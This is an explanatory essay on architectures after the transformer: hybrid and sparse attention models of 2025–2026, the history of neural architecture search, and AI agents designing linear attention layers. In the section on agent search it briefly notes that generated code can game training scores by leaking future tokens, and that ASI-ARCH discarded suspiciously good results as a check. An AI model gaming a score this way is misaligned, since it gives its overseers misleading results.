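On October 30, 2025, two Chinese companies published opposite conclusions about hybrid models. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presented a Moonshot AI model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. It has 20 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 7 of full attention. The paper reported that, on both short and long texts, the model outperformed a full-attention model trained with the same recipe. It also needed up to 75% less cache, about the reduction expected from replacing full attention in 20 of 27 layers, and generated text up to six times as fast at a million tokens.

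The other company, MiniMax, had already built a hybrid with linear attention and just gone back to full attention in all 62 layers of its M2 model. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, gave the reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The company's small hybrids had looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale the hybrid had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks," which require a model to combine several facts. MiniMax then developed a measure of this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but couldn't tell whether the measure would still predict performance in a bigger model.

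MiniMax also tried converting a partly trained full-attention model to sliding-window attention, in which a layer sees only the most recent tokens. Performance fell as texts got longer. Sun attributed the drop to some attention heads that learn to retrieve distant information early in pretraining and hardly change afterward. Developers could leave those heads unconverted, but Sun thought it nearly impossible to find them all.

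Some of Sun's other objections were about software and hardware, much as the "Hardware Lottery" would predict. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention once the input reaches a few thousand tokens, but many linear designs spent much of their time moving data, even during training. They were also more sensitive to rounding errors and lacked good support for prefix caching, which saves work when many requests begin with the same text. Sun considered these problems solvable.

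Moonshot has since solved at least one of them. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a hybrid with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 60 times as many as Kimi Linear. According to Kimi (2026), the company wrote its own prefix caching for the new layers, and more than 90% of the input in coding work now comes from the cache. K3 also shows that a hybrid can work at a very large scale, since it trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's tests. But nobody has trained a full-attention model of the same size on the same data, so it is unknown whether the hybrid design weakened K3's reasoning.

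### What large models use in 2026

The table shows some recent open models. A sparse attention layer can search the whole text but then applies attention to only a small selection of it.

| Model | Release | Layers with a fixed-size memory or short window | Layers that can search the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | None | 3 full, 57 sparse |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 69 linear | 24 full |
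| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | 34 linear | 11 sparse |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | August 2026 | 3 in 4, linear | 1 in 4, full |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September 2026 | 60 sliding-window | 10 full |
| K2-Horizon | September 2026 | None | All full |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 69 linear | 24 sparse |

Three linear layers for each attention layer has become a common ratio. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next used it in 2025, and AliceAI uses it too. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) predicted in July that Qwen's next flagship, whose design was still secret, would keep about a quarter of its layers as attention. The prediction was correct, but it was fairly safe because the previous models in the series had the same ratio. Other hybrids use very different ratios. AI21's Jamba has seven Mamba layers for each attention layer, and Nvidia's Nemotron-H also combines Mamba with attention.

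Tan and colleagues classified 58 model releases by their attention design. None of the 6 from 2022 and 2023 were hybrids, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 from 2026 (up to September 22). They selected the releases by hand. They also counted models that mix full attention with sliding windows as hybrids, so these figures overstate the spread of linear attention. Of the 11 strong open models they examined in September, 5 had linear layers.

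Linear layers account for only part of the saving in K3's cache. K3 stores one compressed vector of 512 numbers per token in each of its 24 attention layers, while Llama 3.1 70B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 80 layers. At 2 bytes per number, K3 needs 24 × 512 × 2 = 24,576 bytes per token, about one thirteenth as much as Llama. Compression reduces the cache by a factor of 4, and having 24 layers with a cache instead of 80 reduces it by a further factor of 3.3. Compressing the cache, which leaves attention in place, has therefore helped as much as replacing attention layers.

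**Sparse attention** reduces computation while keeping access to individual tokens. When MiniMax changed its approach again in 2026, it chose this method over linear attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a small extra attention head that scores blocks of earlier tokens and selects the highest-scoring ones. The main heads then apply exact attention to those blocks. In a model with 109 billion parameters, this performed about as well as full attention and cut attention computation per token by a factor of 28.4 at a context length of a million tokens. The extra head still has to score all the earlier text for each new token, so total computation still grows quadratically with text length, though it is much smaller than with full attention.

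MiniMax says that at a context length of a million tokens, M3 reads prompts 9 times as fast as M2 and generates text 15 times as fast. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* gives M2's limit as 196,608 tokens, so the comparison is at a length M2 wasn't meant to handle.

Kimi K3.1 Pro combines sparse and linear attention. As Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, its 69 linear layers are the same as K3's, but each of the other 24 now attends to at most 2,048 earlier positions for each token. At a million tokens, that is about 0.2% of the text. The model still has to store the rest, because later tokens may attend to it.

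**Mixture-of-experts layers** are now nearly universal in large open models. Ten of the 11 models in Tan and colleagues' comparison use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. K3 activates 16 of its 896 experts, so it uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or less than 4%. This reduces computation but doesn't shrink the key-value cache, so developers combine it with a kind of attention that needs less memory.

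### Replacement or repair?

Sparse attention modifies the transformer rather than replacing it, because it applies the same operation to fewer tokens. Mixture-of-experts models and diffusion language models also still use the transformer.

Hybrids are harder to classify. In K3, 69 of 93 layers use a recurrent memory to carry information between tokens. That is a different kind of operation, which a paradigm shift requires. These layers also seem to do more than save memory. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), full attention performs the lookup in hybrid models, but linear attention helps build the query that determines what is looked up.

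The case against calling this a shift is stronger for now. Hybrids with linear layers have not become the default, since 6 of the 11 strong open models don't use linear layers. All 11 can still look up individual tokens, including the 5 that use linear layers. When Moonshot updated K3, it made the attention layers more efficient but didn't remove any. In 2017, by contrast, the transformer dropped recurrence completely. A leading language model with no attention layers would be good evidence of a shift.

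Linear attention also seems to have brought a smaller gain than the transformer did. Kimi reports that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor, K2. That figure includes the effects of the new attention layers, new connections across the depth of the network, sparser experts and better data, so linear attention can account for only part of it. Switching from LSTMs to transformers gave a larger gain than that even in Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments. The clearest benefit of linear layers is that they process long texts more efficiently. This matters a great deal to companies that run AI agents for hours, but it doesn't show up in a comparison of training compute.

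### The case for a successor

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects someone to find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Several groups are now looking for one, and most consider the computing resources needed to process long texts a secondary problem.

One complaint about transformers is their fixed depth. Information passes through at most about a hundred layers before the model must produce a token, however hard the question is. Reasoning models get around this by writing intermediate steps, each of which sends the text through the network again. Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini, considers this an inefficient workaround because the model has to write the steps one token at a time. He and Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, founded Core Automation to develop a new architecture.

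Tworek is mainly concerned that models stop learning once they are in use. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese-language account of an interview with both founders, explains why. A model can use new information in its prompt, but it loses that information when the session ends. Further training changes the model permanently, but it takes a lot of data and can damage the model's existing knowledge. Tworek wants an architecture with a built-in way to learn from experience. The founders don't insist on abandoning the transformer to build one.

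Zuzanna Stamirowska, chief executive of the startup Pathway, made a similar argument in a September 2026 interview with Ben Lorica. Stamirowska said transformers are "naturally ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience," and that reasoning shouldn't have to take place in words. Pathway's alternative is an architecture named BDH. The version discussed in the interview has 150 million parameters, so K3 is more than 18,000 times as large.

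Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced its Frontier Intelligence Group the same month. Its chief technology officer, Llion Jones, co-invented the transformer. Sakana AI (2026) lists hallucination, poor handling of new situations and high energy use as problems researchers haven't been able to fix. It also points out that animals learn continuously and from far less data, and concludes that it would be surprising if no major breakthroughs were left. This is a reasonable argument that something better is possible, but it doesn't show that the improvement has to come from the architecture, since brains also differ from language models in how they learn and what they learn from.

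Jones also argues that the transformer's success has changed incentives, leaving researchers less free to do the kind of work that produced it. Sakana AI warns that the first version of a new paradigm may perform worse than the current one, as neural networks did for decades. If so, a poor early result is weak evidence against a new design, but it is also hard to tell a promising idea from a bad one.

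The most prominent move came in June 2026, when Noam Shazeer, another of the transformer's inventors and a co-lead of Gemini, left Google for OpenAI. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said Shazeer would lead architecture research. 字母榜's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026), a Chinese-language column, presents the move as the start of a search for what comes after the transformer. But the job could just as well involve improving the transformer, and Shazeer, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper on mixture-of-experts layers, has done both kinds of work. The move does show that OpenAI thinks architecture research merits a senior hire.

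### The reply that the current design still improves

Sakana AI itself concedes that researchers can maintain progress by adjusting the current design. Reasoning models overcame part of the depth problem without a new architecture, and hybrids have incrementally reduced the computing resources needed to process long texts. Each improvement raises the standard a successor must meet, and no proposed successor has yet matched a leading language model across general tasks.

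Small experiments don't reliably show which architecture might replace the transformer. According to the column on his move, Shazeer has warned that an improvement in a small model may not survive in the largest training runs. BDH could fail in the same way, or it could gain on the transformer with scale, as the transformer did on the LSTM.

The case for keeping the transformer is weakest on learning after deployment. Linear attention has a memory that learns as the model processes text, but developers use it as a more efficient record of the current text, not as a lasting store of skills. Longer prompts and saved notes let a model use past experience without changing its weights. If that proves good enough for agents that work on the same project for weeks, the main practical argument for a successor will be much weaker.

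## What did automated architecture search find before language models?

People designed nearly all the architectures that came to dominate deep learning, but since 2016 computer programs have also searched for new ones. This neural architecture search (NAS) produced efficient image-recognition networks that developers used on phones, as well as some improvements to the transformer. It has not produced a paradigm shift, but that is weak evidence that it can't, because people limited nearly all of these programs to options that didn't include one.

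### The three parts of a search

The search space is the set of architectures the program may consider. It limits what the search can discover, as the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) points out. The search strategy determines which candidates to try next. The program also estimates how good each candidate is, usually by training it for a while and measuring its accuracy on held-out data.

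If a network has ten layers and each can have 3×3, 5×5 or 7×7 filters, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 candidates. Training them all on one graphics processor (GPU), at an hour each, would take almost seven years. A good search strategy reduces the number of candidates to test, and a faster way to estimate performance reduces the time spent on each. Neither can find a network with attention layers, because none of the candidates has them.

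### A search with 800 GPUs

The modern wave of research began with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), which searched for a convolutional network to classify the tiny images of CIFAR-10. A small LSTM, the controller, chose each layer's filter height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7), its number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64) and which earlier layers fed into it. Even without the choice of connections, each layer has 64 options, so there are about 10²⁷ possible networks with 15 layers.

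In each round, the controller drew one choice at a time from its current probabilities until it had described a complete network. The program then built that network, trained it for 50 passes through 45,000 images and tested it on 5,000 others. The reward R was the cube of the accuracy. Finally, the program changed the controller's weights in the direction

(R − b) · ∇log P

where P is the probability the controller had given to this architecture and b is a running average of earlier results. If the average reward is 0.729 (90% accuracy) and a new network is 93% accurate, its reward is 0.804. The difference is positive, so the controller becomes more likely to make those choices again. A network with 85% accuracy earns 0.614, which makes its choices less likely.

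Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller, each training eight candidate networks, so 800 GPUs trained 800 networks at once. The candidates started with six layers, and the search added two more after every 1,600 candidates. After 12,800 candidates, Zoph and Le took the most accurate network, tuned its learning rate and a few other settings, and trained it fully.

The best network from this basic search space had an error of 5.50%. Letting the controller also choose how far each filter moves between positions enlarged the space, and the error rose to 6.01%. The error fell to 4.47% in a version with two pooling layers, which shrink the image grid, at positions the researchers had chosen. They then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which lowered the error to 3.65%. With this human help, the search roughly matched DenseNet, a hand-designed network in which layers receive the outputs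 of many earlier ones, which had an error of 3.74%, or 3.46% in a refined version.

### How the cost fell

Later papers report different lengths for this search. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a more recent survey with the same main title, gives two weeks, while Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) give 28 days in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*. On 800 GPUs, these come to 11,200 and 22,400 GPU-days.

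**Repeated cells.** Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues reduced the computation needed by searching for small, repeatable cells instead of a whole network. People fixed the overall layout, and the controller designed two cells to repeat within it: one that keeps the size of the image grid and one that halves it. Each cell had five blocks. For each block, the controller picked two inputs, an operation for each and a way to combine the results. It chose from 13 operations that the researchers had selected because they were common in published convolutional networks.

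The search took four days on 500 GPUs. Because a cell works at any image size, the researchers could search on CIFAR-10 and then stack more copies of the cell for ImageNet. The resulting network, NASNet, reached 82.7% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. The largest version of the hand-designed SENet had the same accuracy but needed almost twice as much arithmetic per image.

**Weight sharing** removed most of the remaining computation. Earlier searches trained every candidate from scratch, measured its accuracy and discarded its weights. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, instead built one large network that contained every candidate. Candidates that use a 3×3 filter at the same position share that filter's weights. Their method, ENAS, alternates between training the shared weights on randomly drawn candidates and training the controller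 while those weights stay fixed. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU.

The drawback is that shared weights are a compromise between many architectures. According to *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019), this keeps any single architecture from reaching its best performance during the search, so the ranking of candidates may be wrong. ENAS therefore retrains its final choice from scratch.

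**DARTS**, which Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) introduced, has no controller. At each connection in a cell it runs all the candidate operations and mixes their outputs:

output = Σ p_o · o(x)

Here o(x) is the output of operation o, and p_o is that operation's share of the mixture. Each operation has a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares, as it does in attention. Mixing the operations instead of choosing one gives the scores a gradient, so gradient descent can adjust them along with the weights. With three operations and all scores at zero, each share is a third. If training moves the scores to 2, 0 and −1, the shares become 84%, 11% and 4%. At the end, DARTS discards the weaker operations and trains the remaining network from scratch.

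DARTS adjusts the weights on one half of the training images and the scores on the other half. When the researchers adjusted both on all the images, the resulting networks did worse than their random-search baseline. They also acknowledged that removing the weaker operations changes the network that the search had optimized, which could hurt the result.

The table gives CIFAR-10 errors with and without cutout, a training technique that blanks out a square of each image. The searches used different types of GPU, so their compute figures are only roughly comparable.

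| Method | Search cost (GPU-days) | Parameters | Error without cutout | Error with cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 11,200–22,400 | 37.4 million | 3.65% | |
| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 3.3 million | 3.41% | 2.65% |
| ENAS | 0.5 | 4.6 million | 3.54% | 2.89% |
| DARTS | 4 | 3.3 million | | 2.76% |

The compute needed for a search fell by a factor of thousands, while the error of the resulting networks stayed about the same or improved. But adding cutout, a data augmentation method, lowered NASNet-A's error by 0.76 points. That is about three times the 0.24 points by which NASNet-A without cutout improved on Zoph and Le's network, though NASNet-A was also far smaller.

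### Networks that people used

EfficientNet is probably the best-known success. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, used a search to find a small network, B0, that maximized

accuracy × (FLOPs / 400 million)^(−0.07)

Using twice the target amount of arithmetic multiplies a network's score by 0.95, so the network needs about 5% higher accuracy to compensate. B0 reached 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.0% for a 50-layer ResNet that needed 11 times as much arithmetic per image.

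The search that produced EfficientNet-B0 chose filter sizes, numbers of channels and numbers of layers. People took the search space from an earlier project. They also supplied the main building block, MobileNetV2's hand-designed block with SENet's channel weighting added, and worked out how to enlarge B0. For each doubling of compute, they made the network 1.2 times as deep and 1.1 times as wide, and the image 1.15 times as large on each side. The amount of arithmetic is proportional to depth and to the squares of width and image size, so it grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² = 1.92, or about 2.

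The largest version, B7, matched the previous record of 84.3% with 8.4 times fewer parameters. Much of that accuracy came from the scaling rule, which also improved ResNet and the hand-designed MobileNets. ResNets with a modern training recipe later came close to B7's accuracy.

The contributions are easier to separate in MobileNetV3, a network for phones. *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) based the larger of its two models on MnasNet-A1, a network found by an earlier automated search. A second automated method then trimmed the layers in small steps, each time keeping the change that gave the best trade-off between speed and accuracy.

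People then redesigned the slow layers at the beginning and end of the network, changes that were "outside of the scope of the current search space." They also introduced a nonlinear function that phones can calculate quickly. The final network matched MnasNet-A1's 75.2% accuracy on ImageNet but took 51 milliseconds per image on a Pixel 1 phone instead of 71. The redesigned layers account for about 9 of the 20 milliseconds saved.

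*MobileDets* (2020) measured how much a better search space helped in networks that locate objects in images. A search over one type of block raised average precision, a standard score for this task, by 1.6 points over a hand-designed network. After people added ordinary convolutions to the search space, another search gained a further 1.6 points, so improving the options raised the score as much as the first search had.

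### How much better than random?

Even a randomly chosen architecture may do well if people have already filled the search space with good options. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) therefore recommends two controls. Random sampling picks one architecture at random, so its expected score is the average score across the space. Random search tries many architectures and keeps the best.

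Early papers used weak controls. Pham and colleagues tested only one random recurrent cell on the Penn Treebank. Its perplexity was 81.2, compared with 55.8 for the cell ENAS found. Li and Talwalkar's *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS, which was enough to try more than 300 cells because the program stopped training the poor ones early. The paper also tested random search with shared weights.

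| Method | Perplexity on Penn Treebank (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| ENAS, published / retrained by the DARTS team | 56.3 / 58.6 |
| DARTS, published / repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 55.7 / 55.9 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights, two runs | 55.5 / 56.5 |
| Hand-designed LSTM with a more flexible output layer | 54.4 |

Random search did about as well as the specialized search methods. A hand-designed LSTM with a different output layer beat them all, though Li and Talwalkar thought their own cell would also improve with that layer. On CIFAR-10, random search with early stopping had an error of 2.85%, compared with ENAS's published 2.89%, though DARTS was still slightly better. Results also varied enough between two runs of the same method that a lead of half a point means little. Of 12 recent conference papers on new search methods, none provided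 everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight search methods with random sampling on five image datasets. For each method, they trained eight architectures it found and eight random ones from the same search space, using the same training recipe. The random architectures were better on average in 13 of the 40 comparisons. Only one method beat random sampling on all five datasets.

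Yang and colleagues found that the largest gain from searching on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points, while changing the training recipe for a set of random architectures made a difference of more than 3 points. They also trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space, whose accuracy ranged from 96.2% to 97.6% and averaged 97.03%. DARTS's published error of 2.76%, or 97.24% accuracy, is within one standard deviation of that average. Replacing the usual operations with deliberately inefficient ones lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points, so most of the accuracy came from the layout that people had fixed.

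Search may still be useful despite these controls. Yang and colleagues tested only methods that need fairly little compute, on small image datasets and for accuracy alone. They did not test the kind of search behind MobileNetV3, which has to balance accuracy against speed on a particular chip. Pham and colleagues also reported clear gains from search on CIFAR-10. When ENAS was used to design entire networks, the error was 4.23%, compared with 5.86% for a random network. When it was used to design cells, the error was 3.54%, compared with 6.77% for random cells. But again they tried only one random architecture of each kind.

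### Searches over transformers and whole algorithms

David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le applied evolutionary search to translation in *The Evolved Transformer* (2019). The program kept a population of architectures, made random changes to the better ones and dropped the worse ones. It started from the transformer and could combine attention with convolutions and other layers. The architecture it found kept attention but added convolutions and parallel branches. On English–German translation, this architecture matched the large original transformer with about 38% fewer parameters, and at a size small enough for phones, it scored 0.7 BLEU higher than the transformer.

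The Evolved Transformer's advantage did not carry over well to Narang and colleagues' comparison of transformer modifications, where it had a slightly higher pretraining loss than a plain transformer of similar size.

*Primer* (2021), by So, Wojciech Mańke and colleagues, searched directly for better language models in a more detailed space, built from basic operations such as additions and matrix multiplications. Most of the gain came from two simple changes: squaring the output of the nonlinear function and applying a small convolution to the queries, keys and values. At 500 million parameters, Primer needed about a quarter of the compute of a standard transformer to reach the same quality, and its advantage grew with scale in the team's tests.

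Primer had less influence than one might expect from a fourfold saving. Nvidia used its squared ReLU function in the Nemotron-4 models, but many other developers chose the hand-designed SwiGLU. Like Primer, linear attention layers such as Kimi Delta Attention use short convolutions on queries, keys and values, though their designers may have got the idea elsewhere.

*AutoML-Zero* (2020), by Esteban Real, Chen Liang and colleagues, removed most of the human design. It started with empty programs and used evolution to fill them with basic mathematical operations for setting up a model, making predictions and learning from errors. The search rediscovered two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent. On simplified CIFAR-10 tasks with two categories, its best algorithm reached about 84% accuracy, compared with 82% for a hand-designed two-layer network, and also beat that network on several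 other image datasets. These models were very small and far less accurate than convolutional networks. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) say this approach requires a prohibitive amount of computation.

### Could a search have found the transformer?

None of these searches produced a paradigm shift, but for most of them the search space ruled one out, so their results are weak evidence that automated search can only refine existing designs. Seven months before the transformer appeared, Zoph and Le were also searching for better recurrent cells. Every candidate calculated its output from the current word and the network's previous state, so none could access individual earlier words. Even a perfect search strategy with unlimited compute would have returned a recurrent cell.

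These image searches were even less able to find diffusion models, because they fixed the training objective and varied only the network. They also ranked candidates by classification accuracy, which does not measure how well a model generates images.

The way a search estimates quality can also prevent it from finding an architecture shift. Vision transformers did worse than ResNets until they were trained on many millions of images. A search that evaluated candidates on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would probably have rejected a vision transformer even if its search space had contained one.

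The Evolved Transformer and Primer are better evidence for the pessimistic view, because their search spaces allowed larger departures and the architectures they found still used attention. But evolution usually changes a few things at a time and drops candidates that perform worse, while a new paradigm may need many changes that help only in combination. If it required ten specific choices with ten options each, a random candidate would have one chance in 10 billion of containing them all. At 12,800 candidates per search, finding it by chance would take about 780,000 searches the size of Zoph and Le's.

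AutoML-Zero is the best counterexample, since it made a major conceptual step by arriving at neural networks and gradient descent from basic mathematics. But people already knew that solution and had chosen operations and tasks suited to it. This shows that search can make such a step when the search space allows it and the problems are small enough to test candidates with little compute.

These results therefore reflect the search spaces people built more than the limits of automation. Jeong and colleagues note that people still have to design these spaces and rebuild them for each new task, so their method has a language model write the space first.

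## Can AI agents invent architectures?

AI agents have designed new network layers that slightly outperform the human designs they started from. The agents write each candidate as code, so people no longer have to list the options in advance, as they did for earlier searches. But people still chose the problem, the rules and the scoring method, and the best-documented results refine a kind of layer that people had already invented.

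### Searching over code

Zoph and Le's search chose each layer from 64 options, not counting its connections to other layers. A language model can write any layer that a programming library such as PyTorch can run, including operations that nobody thought to list. It has also learned from much of the research literature, so its first attempts are far better than random programs.

This freedom brings new ways to fail. Generated code may crash, or it may score well in training by using information it shouldn't have. For example, if a layer accidentally gives each token access to later tokens, the model can predict the next word almost perfectly in training and still be useless for writing text. Developers therefore check the language model's work. An agent proposes a design and writes the code, a program tests the code and trains a small model, and the agent gets the results before proposing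 another design.

### 1,773 experiments on linear attention

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a system of this kind, ASI-ARCH, to look for better linear attention layers, which store information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. Their paper, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, is a revised version of *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. They started from DeltaNet, a human design that uses the delta rule.

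The agents, built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, could draw on about 150 notes the researchers had prepared from some 100 papers. For each experiment, the program chose one of the ten best designs so far as a parent and four others as references. An agent then wrote a modified layer. Other agents rejected near-copies of earlier ideas, looked for errors and repaired code that crashed. The program also discarded any model whose loss fell more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because a gap that large probably meant the model had access to the answers.

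Each design's score was the average of three numbers between 0 and 1. Two measured improvement over DeltaNet, one in loss and the other on benchmarks. The third was a language model's rating of the design's novelty, simplicity and efficiency.

| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Designs tested | Designs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 |
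| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | About 150 | 105 |
| Final comparison | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | |

The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, half of them for exploration. The next table gives each design's average accuracy in the final comparison. The first three designs are by humans, and the other five come from ASI-ARCH.

| Design | 8 tests used in the search | 6 new tests | All 14 |
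|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76% | 44.74% | 51.04% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09% | 44.28% | 50.46% |
| Mamba2 | 56.47% | 44.61% | 51.38% |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28% | 44.99% | 52.01% |
| HierGateNet | 56.59% | 45.40% | 51.79% |
| ContentSharpRouter | 56.44% | 45.19% | 51.61% |
| PathGateFusionNet | 56.62% | 44.63% | 51.48% |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.74% | 44.93% | 51.11% |

The best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba2's lead of 0.34. But the design's lead was 1.52 points on the tests that had guided the search and only 0.25 on the new ones. A single test, WinoGrande, accounted for almost a third of the 0.97 points. Gated DeltaNet, which people designed to improve on DeltaNet, scored below it, mostly because of one set of yes-or-no questions. Differences of less than a point could therefore easily be noise.

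Perplexity gives better evidence because it averages over many more predictions. On Wikipedia text, FusionGatedFIRNet lowered perplexity to 15.77 from DeltaNet's 17.00, while Mamba2 scored 16.66. This is a real improvement in prediction, at least for models trained on the same amount of text.

On the same hardware, the five new designs trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. DeltaNet could have processed 21% to 48% more text in the time they took, so a comparison at equal training time, rather than on equal amounts of text, might have erased some of their lead. The new designs processed prompts at little more than half DeltaNet's speed, about as fast as Mamba2. ASI-ARCH designed the layers but did not write optimized code for the chip, and better low-level code might narrow these gaps.

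Scores from the exploration stage, which used models with 20 million parameters, were a poor guide to which designs would do best at 340 million. HyenaMAFR had the highest benchmark score at the smaller size, 40.69, but was unremarkable at the larger one. The winner at 340 million had scored only 37.03 at 20 million. FusionGatedFIRNet's advantage over DeltaNet in training loss also shrank with size, from 0.152 to 0.101. There is no sign here of the growing advantage that transformers had over LSTMs, though this doesn't prove that the design scales badly, because a difference in loss isn't a compute-equivalent gain.

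Xu and colleagues found that the number of successful designs rose almost linearly with the number of experiments, and concluded that more compute reliably leads to more discoveries. But three quarters of all candidates passed the first stage, and the target never got harder, so a group that kept testing small variations of one good idea could produce the same trend.

**Where the ideas came from.** The researchers had a language model classify the origin of each design's components.

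| Source of the idea | All 1,773 designs | The 105 successful designs |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| Analysis of earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| Original | 10.1% | 6.6% |

The system learned from its own experiments, and its successful designs drew on those lessons more often, and on original ideas less often, than its other designs did. They mostly combined familiar components, such as gates and convolutions, and rarely used anything exotic. FusionGatedFIRNet, for example, keeps DeltaNet's memory, runs other paths beside it, and gives each path its own gate so that both local and long-range information can get through. These percentages are only as accurate as the model's classifications, which can't be precise when most ideas resemble something already published.

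The rules the system drew from its best designs had some value beyond DeltaNet. When it applied them to three other linear models at 340 million parameters, average accuracy rose by 2.05 points for GLA but only 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2.

The revised paper adds two repetitions of the search with a newer language model. They progressed similarly, but each produced only 120 results, and the researchers compared them by the small-model score. The repetitions are therefore stronger evidence for the search procedure than for the final designs.

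*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader system from the same group. It reports the same 1,773 experiments, 105 designs and final scores as the ASI-ARCH paper, so it is not a replication. It says the final comparison used 100 billion tokens of training text instead of 15 billion. The smaller figure is probably right, because the settings in the ASI-ARCH paper (30,000 steps of 256 passages, each 2,048 tokens long) work out to 15.7 billion.

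### A team with different backgrounds

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues, a group from two American universities and LinkedIn, organized the agents differently. They created 16 from the same model, GPT-6 Astra, and gave each a scientific profile of about 2,000 words. One specialized in estimating changing quantities from noisy data, another in summarizing data streams, and another in how unstable systems behave. Only one profile was about linear attention. Each agent kept private notes, and all of them could read a shared record of proposals and results.

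The team had 80 attempts. After each agent had taken one turn, the program gave the next to whichever agent had the highest value of

average reward + 0.25 · √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of attempts the agent has completed and N is the total for the team, with older attempts counting for less. The reward is the amount by which a design beats the team's best so far, or zero if it doesn't. If N is 30, an agent with five attempts gets a bonus of 0.21 and an agent with one gets 0.46. The agent with one attempt therefore goes first unless the other's average reward is at least 0.25 higher.

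Two other agents reviewed each proposal before another agent wrote the code. A training step for a new design could take at most 1.2 times as long as one for the baseline, a recent human design called Gated DeltaNet-2. Liu and colleagues also matched training compute, so a design that needed more arithmetic per token was trained on fewer tokens. Of the 80 attempts, 63 produced a trained and tested model.

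### What the new memory vector does

The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector alongside the matrix that Gated DeltaNet-2 uses as its memory. The matrix gives a different output for each query, and the vector adds the same amount to every output. They correspond to the slope a and the constant b in the equation of a straight line, y = ax + b.

Without the gates and most of the scaling factors, the update for a token with key k and value v is

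e = v − (Sk + c·m)

m_new = m + c·e

e′ = v − (Sk + c·m_new)

S_new = S + e′kᵀ

where S is the matrix, m is the vector and c is a learned number that sets the vector's influence. The layer measures the error e of the joint prediction, corrects the vector, measures the remaining error e′, and lets the matrix fit that.

Suppose the value is 5, the current prediction is 3, c² is 0.1 and the key has length 1. The error is 2. Correcting the vector raises the prediction by c² × 2 = 0.2, which leaves 1.8 for the matrix. If the matrix went first, it would absorb the whole error and the vector would learn nothing from this token. (In the full version, the gates and scaling factors make both corrections partial.)

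Four agents contributed to this design. The linear attention specialist introduced the vector, building on Parallax, a human design with a similar constant term. Another agent changed the reference point from which the matrix measures its keys, and a third, with a background in adaptive filtering, adjusted the size of the corrections to match. The next version corrected the matrix first. This improved perplexity but hurt retrieval and common-sense reasoning, so a fourth agent, which specialized in prediction, reversed the order.

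### How good is Context-First DeltaNet?

The table compares models with 1.3 billion parameters after equal training compute.

| Model | Training tokens (billions) | Perplexity, Wikipedia text | Common-sense accuracy | Synthetic retrieval | Retrieval from real documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 100.0 | 16.27 | 53.73% | 54.99% | 33.17% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 99.2 | 16.05 | 53.90% | 59.11% | 32.47% |
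| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 87.2 | 16.05 | 52.65% | 66.86% | 32.52% |
| Context-First DeltaNet | 87.2 | 15.74 | 54.53% | 67.29% | 33.41% |

Context-First DeltaNet came first in every column at matched compute, so its results are stronger evidence than ASI-ARCH's. It reduced perplexity by 0.31, more than the 0.22 difference between Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, which were both designed by people. By this measure, the agents' improvement is comparable in size to those people have been making in the same family of architectures.

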